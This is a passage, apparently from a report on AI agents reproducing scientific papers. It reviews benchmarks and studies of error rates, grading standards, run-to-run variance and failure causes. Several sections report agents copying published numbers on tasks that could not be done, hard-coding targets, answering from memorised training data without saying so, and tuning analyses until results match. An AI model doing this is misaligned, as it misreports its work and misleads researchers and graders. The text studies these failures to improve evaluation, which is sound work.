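Severe errors seem to be less common than coding errors in general. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a check that The Economist ran with Refine, a company that verifies research. Several AI models and a human reviewer examined 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. They raised 4,158 issues, and one paper in ten had at least one grave error. In a separate check by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, an AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 AI-written papers. The two checks used different methods, so the rates aren't directly comparable,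 but an agent that reproduces AI-written papers will probably face wrong targets more often.

A small error can change a main result. Schwartz and colleagues tested 1,908 articles by removing small amounts of data. In 963 of them, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%, enough to double it or reverse its sign. Reinhart and Rogoff's seven-country average was just as fragile. It changes from −0.1% to 1.2% when New Zealand is removed.

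A reproduction can miss the published number even when an audit finds no more than minor errors in the new work. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* used an automated pipeline to rebuild the data behind finance papers and re-estimate their main results. For 271 papers, the new estimate was neither within 10% of the published one nor within half a unit of its last decimal place. An auditor examined the new work on these papers and found more than minor errors in only 24. After corrections, 14 of those 24 matched.

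That leaves nearly 250 misses with no known serious mistake in the new code. Some of the original papers could be wrong, but there are other explanations. For 115 papers, the rebuilt data didn't fully follow the paper's rules about what to include. The auditor may also have overlooked some errors.

### Physics papers that matched and still drew criticism

In physics, a reproducer can sometimes compare both the published number and the reproduced one with an experiment. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) gave agents 111 papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, read each paper and redid some of its calculations in two to four hours. They decided which claims they could attempt in that time.

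The agents tested 571 numerical claims. Their results were within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of the claims and within 10% for 83.2%. Some of these targets were easy to match. For lattice constants, which describe the spacing of atoms in a crystal, 62 of 63 results were within 5%, and the median difference was only 0.25%, so a 5% tolerance is far too wide to detect a subtle mistake.

The agents raised substantive concerns about the methods in 47 of the 111 papers (42%), without being asked to criticise them. Huang graded 100 of the papers as reproduced, exactly or qualitatively, so at least 36 of the 47 criticised papers were also reproduced. For these papers, matching the published results did not show whether the method was sound.

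One of the concerns was about tungsten disulfide, a material that can form sheets a few atoms thick. The paper gave 571 millielectronvolts for its spin–orbit splitting, a gap between energy levels that depends on the electrons' spin. The agent got 429, which is 25% lower and would count as a miss under any of the tolerances discussed so far. But when it used the same approach on a similar material, molybdenum disulfide, its result was within 2% of the paper's, which made a general fault in its calculation less likely. Huang later compared the results with experiments, which give 400 to 410, much closer to the agent's number than to the published one.

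Another paper gave the energy with which a gas molecule sticks to a surface as 142 rydbergs, which is at least a thousand times larger than is physically possible. The agent noticed this while reading. A correct calculation most likely could not have matched the number.

Only three of the 88 concerns arose while an agent was reading, and one of those was about a corrupted file. Another 22 came after a calculation failed, 49 after the agent compared a successful calculation with the paper, and 14 after further cross-checks. Huang concludes that criticism comes from reproducing a paper, not from reading it. The instructions may explain part of this, since Huang told the agents to reproduce the papers rather than look for errors. AuditOwl was told to look for discrepancies and found hundreds by inspecting code, though it also ran tests for about half of them.

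A concern isn't a confirmed error either. Huang had 12 papers processed separately on two machines. The two agents raised some of the same kinds of concern about seven of the papers, but for two of those seven, the only shared concerns were about problems with the agents' own calculations.

### Which standard fits which aim

People who grade by matching can rightly reply that an agent should repeat the authors' errors if the aim is to test the authors' code. If someone reran Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet and quietly corrected the formula, the result would no longer show whether that spreadsheet produced the published figure.

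The reply doesn't cover reproductions with other aims. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read Paper Write Code Agentic Reproduction Social Science Results*, distinguish between reruns, reimplementations, and tests of whether the results survive other reasonable choices. An error in the original needs different treatment in each of these, and in a fourth case, where the aim is to find out why two results differ.

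| Aim | What to follow | What to do with an error in the original | What a match means |
|---|---|---|---|
| To check that the released code gives the published number | The authors' code | Keep it | The code gives the number, whether or not the number is right |
| To check that the described method gives the published number | The paper's text | Leave it out, unless the text describes it | Undescribed steps probably made little difference, or the new program repeats them |
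| To explain why two results differ | Both | Add and remove it | The error accounts for the difference, if the number matches only with the error |
| To find out whether the conclusion is right | The best available analysis | Correct it | Very little, unless the published analysis was sound |

Kapoor and Narayanan define a finding as reproducible only if the code and data are available and the researchers analysed the data correctly. They think requiring only that the original code give the same result is too narrow, because a study with an outright bug would pass. By their standard, Reinhart and Rogoff's −0.1% is not reproducible, although Herndon and colleagues reproduced it. Whether the figure counts as reproducible depends on the standard, so anyone who reports a reproduction rate should say which one they used.

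For a benchmark like RECLAIM, which aims to measure whether agents can reproduce published results, the published number is a reasonable target for most papers. Cases where an agent finds an error are harder. Instead of choosing between matching the paper and correcting it, the agent can report two numbers, one with the error and one without. A grader who accepts only one number will penalise the agent for either repeating the error or correcting it, depending on which number it submits.

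A grader also can't accept every claim that the original was wrong, since an agent could make that claim to excuse a bad reimplementation. Herndon and colleagues had strong evidence because they identified the faulty formula and showed that putting all four causes back reproduced the published number. This test requires the authors' code, or at least enough detail to reconstruct the error. With only the public data, they might have shown that growth averaged 2.2%, but they couldn't have explained the −0.1%.

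## What happens when the reproducer can see the number it must reach?

Herndon and colleagues could tell that they had explained Reinhart and Rogoff's −0.1% because they knew the number they were looking for. Most people and agents that reproduce a paper have also read its results. Knowing the results helps them find mistakes, but it can also lead them to match the published number without using the method that produced it.

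A visible target can shape a result in several ways, listed here from the crudest to the subtlest:

- Copying: the agent reports the paper's number as its own result.
- Hard-coding: the agent types the number into its program, so that running the program appears to produce it.
- Recall: the agent remembers the number or the finding from its training data, even if nobody shows it the paper.
- Searching: the agent tries different settings, samples or formulas until one result comes close, and reports that one.
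- Selective debugging: the agent looks for errors while its number disagrees with the paper, and stops looking once it agrees.

A grader who reads the records of a run can often catch copying and hard-coding, and RECLAIM's auditor looks for both. Selective debugging is much harder to catch, because every correction the agent makes may be valid.

### Copying when the analysis is impossible

If a result is reproducible, a copied number and a computed number look the same. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, got around this problem by including some questions that nobody could answer from the files provided. Their benchmark has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Each task asks for one result, such as a coefficient in a table. The agents get each paper's code and data, so the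 tasks are mostly reruns.

For 211 of the tasks, the team ran the authors' code three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. For the other ten, the necessary data were missing, so the correct answer was "No Data". One paper, for example, measured how many people cheat on online surveys in Germany and the United States, but the authors had released only the German data. An agent could calculate the German figure, 0.236, but had to answer "No Data" for the American one.

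Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, running each three times without web access. In the first test, the agents got only code and data, after research assistants had removed titles, authors' names and saved results. In the second, the agents also got the paper. In the third, a prompt written as if by the project's lead researcher asked them to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the paper's.

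| What the agent had | Claude Code, all 221 tasks | Claude Code, ten impossible tasks | Codex, all 221 tasks | Codex, ten impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Code, data and the paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, the paper and the prompt | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

With the paper available, Claude Code gave a wrong answer in 11 of 30 attempts at the ten impossible tasks, usually by taking a number from the text. Its overall score still rose, because those tasks make up less than 5% of the benchmark and its accuracy on the other 211 went from about 93% to 96%. The paper may have helped it understand the code, but some of the gain could also come from copying, since a copied number counts as correct on those 211 tasks.

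The effect of the prompt depends on the baseline. Alizadeh and colleagues give Codex's starting score on the impossible tasks as 100% in one place and 90% in another, probably because it scored 100% without the paper and 90% with it. The agents also had the paper in the prompt test, so 90% is the fairer baseline, and the prompt lowered Codex's score by 30 points. Claude Code's score had already fallen when it was given the paper, and adding the prompt did not lower it further. It went from 63.3% to 70.0%.

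The prompt also made Codex more persistent. Without the paper or the prompt, it failed to produce an answer for 17.8% of all tasks, compared with 0.5% when it had both. An agent under pressure to reach a known result may keep fixing a broken program when it would otherwise have given up, which is useful if the result can be computed.

Ten tasks are too few for precise estimates, and repeating them three times doesn't make them thirty independent tests. Codex's drop from 100% to 90% could come from one task that it got wrong in every run. Claude Code's drop is too large to come from a single task, but another set of ten could give a rather different percentage.

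### Masking the numbers

The obvious way to stop agents from copying a paper's numbers is to remove them. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this for 20 astrophysics papers, divided into 111 tasks with help from the papers' authors. The agents get the data and the text but must write the code themselves. An answer counts as correct if every number in it is within a tolerance that the paper's authors chose.

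The team masked each paper by having a language model copy out the text in paragraph-sized pieces, replacing each target number with a marker. They then had a model search the masked version for remaining values. This cost less than five dollars per paper. They also removed the figures, since an agent might read a value off a graph.

Ye and colleagues then repeated the test with the numbers left in. The instructions still told the agents not to use results quoted in the paper and called this cheating.

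| Model | Average score with masking | Score in one run without masking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 23% |
| o3 | 16% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 19% |

The team reports that some agents scored at least 15 to 20% higher by copying values. In these figures, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more than 15 percentage points. Three others gained between seven and nine, and the remaining three, including the two newest models, gained nothing. There was only one run without masking, so the smaller differences could partly be due to chance.

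Claude Opus 4.6 is newer than any model in the table and still took numbers from papers when the data were missing, so newer models have not all stopped copying. In ReplicationBench, copying often came after several failed attempts at the task, and in the social science benchmark it occurred where no attempt could succeed. An agent that can do the calculation has less reason to copy, so copying is most likely in the cases where a grader most needs to know that the reproduction failed.

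### Memory and informed guessing

Masking a paper doesn't remove its numbers from a model that saw them in training. To measure the effect of memory, Ye and colleagues had the agents guess every answer without running code. The share of correct guesses ranged from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 8.3% for o3. They don't consider this a serious problem but caution that the true effect could be larger.

With no calculation, o3 got 8.3% of the answers right, about half the 16% it scored when it could run code. These may be easy answers that it would also have computed correctly, so memory doesn't necessarily explain half of its score. The problem is much smaller for GPT-5, which scored about 2% by guessing and 18% by computing.

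A paper's title might also help a model remember the paper's results. Alizadeh and colleagues tested their two agents on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, where agents normally see the title and the authors' names. Both agents answered all 54 tasks correctly. With the names removed, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%.

The team concluded that the agents had partly been retrieving answers instead of reproducing them. That is plausible, especially as CORE-Bench has been public since 2024, but the drop has other possible causes. Removing names from files can break a program or take away useful hints about what it does. Codex produced no answer for 16.7% of the tasks after the change, compared with none before, which accounts for most of its drop. When it knew the title, it may have answered from memory on tasks it could not complete, or the edited code may have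 been harder to run.

Memory seems to have mattered little on the team's own benchmark, where the names were always missing. Claude Code could identify the title, authors, journal and year of only 11.1% of the papers from their code and data, and Codex could do this for none of them. Claude Code also did about as well on papers published after its training data ended (96.2%) as on earlier ones (93.3%).

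Findings that aren't numbers are easier to guess. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that studies how language models work internally, and compared its conclusions with published ones. In one of its six tasks, a small model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". A well-known 2022 paper had identified the attention heads responsible (parts of the model that carry information from one word to another) and described the function of each. The agent had to work out those functions by running experiments.

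The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, and the agent's results looked competitive with those of human experts. But when the team asked Claude about the task without having it run any experiments, it listed the heads by number and described what they did. GPT-5, which graded the agent's answers, had also memorized much of the paper.

The agent recognised the task and knew the published answers, but its normal work did not make this obvious. It never said so, it mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and its own answers contained mistakes. A grader who assumed that a model with a good memory would give perfect answers would have concluded that the agent did not know the published ones.

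On another task, tracking which object is in which box, Claude said it didn't know the published findings but guessed an explanation close to the real one. Haklay and colleagues point out that researchers have studied only a few such tasks in detail, so there are few plausible explanations. A good guess is much more likely to be right there than on a task whose answer is a number to three decimal places.

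To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. If the agent had relied only on memory, this would have made no difference. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so it was using the evidence. Below that level its accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible.

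Recall can also hide errors in the published work. One paper described an attention head as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts, the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that repeated the published description from memory would have scored higher, even though its answer would have been less accurate.

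### Searching until the number appears

An agent can also run real code on real data and still adjust the analysis to match the published number. Alizadeh and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the authors' code gives an effect of 0.12 but the paper reports 0.18. The agent changes the control variables, drops part of the sample, or calculates a variable differently until the program produces 0.18, and each change might be defensible.

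How much this weakens a match depends on how many versions the agent tries. An earlier example assumed that 80% of faithful programs and 5% of unfaithful ones match, which gives a likelihood ratio of 16. Suppose the agent tries ten versions of an unfaithful program, each with an independent 5% chance of matching. The probability that at least one matches is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Even if a faithful program now always matches, the likelihood ratio is only 2.5, so a match raises the probability of faithfulness from 50% to 71% instead of 94%. With 50 versions, 92% of unfaithful programs match, and the probability rises only to 52%. Real versions of one program give similar results, so ten of them count for less than ten independent tries. But an agent that sees which changes bring its result closer to the published number can search much more efficiently than by making independent tries.

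*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how seeing the published results affects a reproduction. The researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 study of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. For each coefficient, the study gives an odds ratio (the size of the effect), a z-score (the effect divided by its uncertainty) and a marker of statistical significance. Given a description of the methods but not the published table, Codex matched all three exactly for 1.1% of the coefficients. Given the table as well, it did so for 39.4%. Claude Code stayed below 1% in both cases.

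The table didn't help Codex with the odds ratios, which matched 58.1% of the time without it and 56.9% with it. The gain must have come mainly from the z-scores, which also depend on how a program calculates uncertainty. Codex may have tried different calculations until the z-scores agreed. The team suggests that some runs recovered the routine and rounding that the original authors used. If so, the target helped Codex write a more faithful program, because the numbers contained information about the method that the description left out. Two runs matched almost everything and others almost nothing, so the average is a poor guide to a typical run.

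The same team also checked for searching in a more open task, where agents designed their own tests of the immigration hypothesis. In 20 runs per agent, the prompt asked for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code also became less likely to state in advance what would count as support. A grader who compared only the estimates would have missed the change in Claude Code.

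There is less evidence that agents search for a target than that they copy one. They also aren't always good at searching. RECLAIM's agents knew their targets, but most runs in the Reimplement tier still failed to reproduce them.

### Stopping when the number looks right

Selective debugging doesn't require bad intentions. A programmer gets a number that is too low, looks for the reason, finds a bug and fixes it. When the number agrees with the paper, the program seems finished, so the programmer moves on to other work.

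Suppose a new program has four bugs, each equally likely to raise or lower its accuracy by two percentage points. The programmer fixes one bug at a time, in random order, and stops as soon as the result is within one point of the published number.

Each of the four bugs can raise or lower the result, which gives 16 equally likely combinations. In six of them, two bugs raise the result and two lower it, so the program matches immediately and the programmer fixes nothing. In another four, the program matches after two fixes, because the remaining bugs cancel. The programmer finds all four bugs only in the last six. Every program ends up matching the published number, but 10 out of 16 still contain bugs.

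If the programmer had kept looking for bugs regardless of the result, all 16 programs would have ended up correct. The programmer would also have found every bug if each one lowered the accuracy. Most real bugs probably do, so the problem is likely smaller in practice than in this example. But a reader couldn't tell from the final match which programs still had bugs, since debugging until the number matches produces a match every time.

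### Measurements that followed earlier ones

Physicists have had the same worry about measuring constants of nature. A physicist making a new measurement of the speed of light has a kind of target, because they know what earlier experiments found.

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements and recommended values with later, more accurate ones and found that physicists had often been too confident. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated uncertainty. Measurements from the previous decade had agreed more closely with each other than with the true value.

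Physicists may have looked harder for errors when a result differed from the accepted one. But some of these experiments used similar equipment, so a shared fault could have shifted their results in the same direction. We can't tell from the clustering alone which explanation is right.

The best-known example comes from Richard Feynman's 1974 Caltech speech, *Cargo Cult Science*. Robert Millikan had measured the charge of the electron using tiny oil drops, but his result was slightly too low because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, each later result was a little higher than the last. He said that physicists looked for a reason their number might be wrong when it was far above Millikan's, and looked less hard when it was closer.

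The record doesn't show such a steady climb. In the units of the time, Millikan's 1913 value was 4.774, and the modern one is 4.803. Birge's recommended value was still 4.770 in 1929, but by 1941 it was 4.8025. The change came largely from a method that used X-rays and crystals, which gave higher values from the late 1920s. Physicists argued for several years about which method was at fault, and some suspected the crystals. New measurements in the 1930s then showed that Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air was wrong.

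Feynman's explanation is still partly right. Physicists did question the new, higher values before they found the fault in the old one. But they published those values and discussed the disagreement openly rather than quietly adjusting each result until it looked acceptable.

### Hiding the answer

Whatever happened with the electron's charge, physicists took the risk seriously enough to change how they work. In a blind analysis, researchers hide the result from themselves until they have finished checking the method. In an early case from the 1930s, Frank Dunnington needed to know an angle in his apparatus to calculate the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and measured it only after finishing the rest of the analysis. Until then, he couldn't know whether his result agreed with anyone else's.

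Joshua Klein and Aaron Roodman describe later versions in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2005). One is to have the computer add a secret number to the result. The KTeV experiment, which studied the decay of particles called kaons, also hid the sign:

Displayed result = (+1 or −1) × true result + secret constant

Suppose the true result is 5, the secret constant is 12 and the hidden sign is −1. The computer displays 7. If the team corrects a bug and the true result rises to 6, the display falls to 6. The team can see that the correction changed the result by 1, but not whether it moved the result towards earlier measurements or away from them, so they have to judge the correction on its merits.

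The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in *Blind Analysis* (2015) that other fields should adopt the practice. In an experiment with two groups, for example, a colleague could shuffle or disguise the group labels while the researchers decide which data to exclude.

Masking a paper applies the same idea in reverse, by hiding the published result from the agent instead of hiding the new result from the physicist. Either way, nobody can compare the new result with published values while deciding whether the work is finished. Masking is less secure, though, because a model may have memorized the hidden number, whereas nobody could have remembered Dunnington's angle.

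### Debugging with a number and proving with it

A strong argument against hiding the target is that comparing results with known values is one of a programmer's best ways to find bugs. A low score led OpenAI to the missing fish in Seaquest, and RECLAIM's successful agents usually checked the parts they rebuilt against published numbers. Without those numbers, some would have built the rest of the experiment on a faulty baseline.

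Blind analysis doesn't rule out such checks. Physicists can test their programs on simulated data with a known answer, or on real data that don't contain the effect they are looking for. Some bugs are also obvious without a target. In one ReplicationBench run, an agent detected a problem when its selection from a large star catalogue returned no stars. It didn't solve the problem and eventually fell back on a simpler, incorrect method. The published number of stars might have helped it detect that error too.

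An agent can also use the target to settle details the paper leaves open, such as whether SharpZO's starting values have a standard deviation of 0.02 or 0.14. Without the original code, it could try both and keep whichever gives an accuracy closer to 79.42%. This is sensible and may well lead to the right choice. But if the program also contains a bug that lowers its accuracy, the wrong value might come closer to the target by offsetting the bug's effect.

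Once the agent has made that choice, its match with 79.42% is weaker evidence, because it selected the program partly for matching. Somebody who adjusts a kitchen scale until a one-kilogram weight reads one kilogram can't then use that reading to show that the scale is accurate, and has to test it with another weight. The agent likewise needs to be tested against a number it hasn't used, such as a result kept back for a final check.

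A match still provides some evidence when the agent has used the published number as a target. It shows that the program can reach the published result with the settings the agent reports, which rules out any mistake that would have made this impossible. A match on the first run, before any tuning, is much better evidence than a match on the fiftieth, so a reader needs to know how many versions the agent ran and why it stopped.

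## Can a faithful reimplementation miss the published number?

A program can carry out the method exactly and still miss the published number if its random draws differ, it runs on another machine, it uses a later release of the data, or the published number came from an unusually lucky run. A grader who sees only the miss can't tell these causes from a mistake in the code. In RECLAIM, 76 runs used the right pipeline but produced a number outside the tolerance.

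### How much results vary between runs

Results vary little between seeds for some methods and a lot for others. TAMI, the link-prediction method in RECLAIM, varied by only 0.04 points over five seeds. Reinforcement learning results vary far more. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained TRPO ten times to make a simulated robot run, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the averages was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), so the two groups could have been mistaken for different algorithms.

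*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured several sources of variation separately. The largest was usually how examples were split between the training and test sets. A network's random starting values generally contributed less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the training examples.

If a benchmark has a fixed test set, a reimplementer avoids the largest source of variation, the data split. If the authors made their own split and didn't describe it, the reimplementer has to draw a new one. Gundersen and colleagues found this omission in four articles, and of the 20 types of problem they recorded, only one was more closely associated with failed reproduction.

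The problem has returned on a larger scale with language models, because researchers often test their reasoning on very small benchmarks. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds on such benchmarks. One of them, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

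Suppose a paper reports 50% on this test, or 15 problems out of 30. A 5% tolerance allows a difference of 2.5 points, which is less than one problem, so a reproduction must also solve exactly 15. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs of the same program solve the same number of problems only about one time in five.

### Different machines, software and data

Fixing the seed doesn't remove all of this variation. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into pieces, and different GPU models may split them differently. The difference is usually harmless, but when two possible next words are almost equally likely, it can change which one a language model picks,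 and the rest of the output can change too. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same language models on several computing clusters and saw scores on AIME 2024 differ by up to 8 points.

The data can also change. Gundersen and colleagues looked for each dataset online and in five cases found a version that didn't match the article. This mismatch was the problem most closely associated with failure. Seeds missing from the released code were associated with success, probably because readers can only notice missing seeds if there is released code to check.

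A correct program can end up with the wrong data when a medical database changes. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEER-Repro, a benchmark of 20 papers that use SEER, a large American cancer registry. SEER combines regional registries, and researchers commonly used groups of 9, 13 or 18 of them. In April 2022 the National Cancer Institute left Detroit out of its new databases, so the groups shrank to 8, 12 and 17. Researchers generally can't rebuild the old groups of 13 and 18 from the new files.

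Liu and colleagues therefore chose papers that needed only the group of nine, because the institute had kept a separate copy of it with Detroit included, up to 2018. But that copy leaves out about 10,000 borderline tumours, mostly ovarian, that older releases included. A correct count of ovarian tumours can come out lower than one published before the change.

### The best of ten runs

In the cases so far, the published number is as likely to be too low as too high. This no longer holds if the authors run their program several times and report the best result.

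Suppose a method has an average accuracy of 80%, with a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds. The authors try ten seeds and publish the highest accuracy. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected published figure is 81.54%. The program is correct and produced that figure, but most of its runs score lower.

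Take 81.54% as the target, with a tolerance of half a standard deviation. Results from 81.04% to 82.04% then match. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a run scores less than z standard deviations above the mean. The probability that one honest run matches is:

Φ(2.04) − Φ(1.04) = 0.979 − 0.851 = 13%

A second team could also run the program ten times and keep the best result. The best of ten is below a given value only if all ten runs are, which means raising each probability to the tenth power:

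0.979¹⁰ − 0.851¹⁰ = 61%

A third team reports the average of its ten runs. This average varies less than a single run, with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √10, or 0.32 points. To match the published number, it would have to be at least 3.3 standard deviations above its expected value, which happens about once in 2,000 attempts.

The table compares this with a paper whose published number equals the true average.

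| What the reproducer reports | Match if the authors published the best of ten (81.54%) | Match if the authors published the true average (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 13% | 38% |
| The best of ten runs | 61% | 2.5% |
| The average of ten runs | 0.05% | 89% |

All three teams have the same faithful program. If the published number is the authors' best run, the team that measures the method most accurately almost never matches it, while the team that repeats the authors' selection usually does. An agent that knows the target has an even higher chance of matching, 75%, if it keeps whichever of its ten runs comes closest.

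The selection can also make a match count as evidence against the code's faithfulness. A faulty program that picks its checkpoint on the test set, and therefore scores 1.54 points too high on average, would match the inflated target in 38% of single runs, three times as often as the faithful program. If the code had to be one of these two programs, with equal probability before the run, a match would lower the probability that it is faithful from 50% to 25%.

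A miss is also weak evidence that a program is unfaithful. If 13% of faithful programs and 5% of unfaithful ones match the published number, a miss lowers the probability that a program is faithful only from 50% to 48%.

A wide tolerance can hide the problem. RECLAIM's default tolerance of 5% would accept anything from about 77.5% to 85.6% here, so nearly every faithful run would match, but so would many faulty programs. When results vary more, faithful runs often miss even with this tolerance. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the expected best of ten runs is 86.2%. Under the 5% rule, a single run then matches 32% of the time, the best of ten 94%, and the average of ten 7%.

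Researchers do select runs this way. Henderson and colleagues wrote that it was not uncommon in reinforcement learning for people to report only the top few of several trials. Gundersen and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of language processing by Belz and others, in which experiments repeated under the same conditions gave results that were more often worse than the published ones than better. Seed variance alone would raise results as often as it lowered them. Selection would explain the imbalance, but so would mistakes in the repeat experiments, since most mistakes lower a score.

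A published number can be inflated even if nobody deliberately selects a run. If ten teams each try a similar idea once and only the team with the best result writes a paper, the number is as inflated as if one team had reported the best of ten runs. The same effect occurred in psychology because journals preferred significant findings.

### Comparisons with weak baselines

Authors can also make a new method look better by tuning it carefully and leaving the baselines at poor settings. A reproducer may then match the new method's score but find that it doesn't beat a well-tuned baseline.

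Recommender systems, which suggest products or films, are a well-known case. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Six of those seven often did worse than simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. None of the complex neural methods was consistently better than older techniques that also learn from data.

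Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found much the same in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. Metric learning trains a network to place similar pictures close together, and a common score is how often a picture's nearest neighbour shows the same kind of thing. Recent papers had often claimed more than twice the accuracy of ten-year-old methods.

Part of the gain came from newer networks. Before any metric learning, GoogLeNet, which some older papers used, scored about 41% on a collection of bird photographs, and the newer BN-Inception scored about 51%. Some researchers had also used the test set to decide when to stop training. Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and tuned each one on held-out parts of the training data. A method from 2006 then reached about 68% on the bird photographs, and none of the newer methods they tested did better.

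A benchmark that asks an agent to beat a baseline, as RECLAIM does for 21 papers, can penalise careful work in such a field. An agent that implements the new method correctly and tunes the baseline properly may fail, while one that copies the paper's weak baseline passes. If the grader takes the baseline's score from the paper, the agent can pass without anyone learning whether the baseline was any good.

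Gundersen and colleagues cite 2018 studies with similar findings on image generation and language modelling. More recently, Hochlehnert and colleagues retested methods that use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in language models. When they tested every model under the same conditions, most gains were modest and far below the published ones.

Researchers now have a better place to publish such checks. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge became an official NeurIPS track this year and accepted 16 papers, according to its *MLRC 2026* (2026). In one of the award-winning papers, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch re-examined min-p, a rule for choosing a language model's next word. They found that min-p did not beat older rules when each had the same number of settings to try.

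If methods don't get an equal number of tries, one can win simply because its inventors tried more settings. This is the same effect as in the ten-seed example. If 100 settings are equally good and their results differ only by chance, the best result is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten.

### What lay behind 420 misses in cancer research

Finding out why reproductions miss requires investigating each miss, which Liu and colleagues did for SEER-Repro. They broke the findings of the 20 papers into 2,190 claims, each with one number or one qualitative conclusion. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol read each paper and wrote its own code to analyse the registry data. It reproduced 1,694 claims (77.4%), which for most numbers meant coming within 5% of the published value. Another 76 were within 10%, and the remaining 420 failed.

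| Cause of the failure | Claims | Share of the 420 |
|---|---|---|
| The data were unavailable, or had probably changed | 251 | 59.8% |
| The agent made an error | 48 | 11.4% |
| The paper and documentation left the analysis open | 47 | 11.2% |
| The agent had to approximate software it didn't have | 28 | 6.7% |
| Nobody could identify a specific cause | 26 | 6.2% |
| Liu and colleagues suspected an error in their own claim list or grading | 20 | 4.8% |

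By this count, only about 2% of all claims failed because of the agent's errors. If we leave out the 212 claims whose data were unavailable, the success rate rises from 77.4% to 85.6%.

However, Liu and colleagues assigned the causes themselves, and because they had built the agent, they had an interest in finding causes other than its mistakes. They sorted the failures with a language-model prompt, then reviewed its diagnoses against the saved evidence. Missing data are fairly easy to confirm, but they explained the other 39 data cases by causes such as revised records, which are hard to check without the old data.

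The errors they did attribute to the agent were mostly ordinary. In 25 cases it departed from the reported method or comparison, and in 13 it selected the wrong group of patients. The missing software included Joinpoint, a program that divides a trend into straight segments and estimates where the slope changes. If a substitute program puts one of those changes in a different year, the slopes on both sides can differ too, even if the rest of the analysis is right.

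In SEER-Repro, a claim can fail even when the number matches, because the grading model also requires the report to establish that the agent used a valid method. This is stricter than comparing numbers, but the model judges the method from the report and doesn't inspect the complete code.

Liu and colleagues didn't sort the 1,694 successes by cause. Some may contain the same kinds of error but with an effect of less than 5% on the result. The agent therefore made at least 48 errors, unless some of the diagnoses are wrong.

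The size of the misses is another clue to their cause. In a study of second cancers in people who had colorectal cancer when young, the agent matched 32% of the numbers to within 1%, 73% to within 5% and 88% to within 10%. Many of its results were slightly off, as one would expect from revised records or small differences in method. In a study of cervical cancer, it matched 42% to within 1%, but only 56% to within 5% and 58% to within 10%. Most of the remaining numbers were far off or missing, so a wider tolerance would have added few matches.

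### Failed and contradicted claims at ICML 2026

In the summer of 2026, two projects tried to reproduce ICML papers on a much larger scale. Their headline figures, which look alarming, combine claims that were wrong with claims that nobody managed to test properly.

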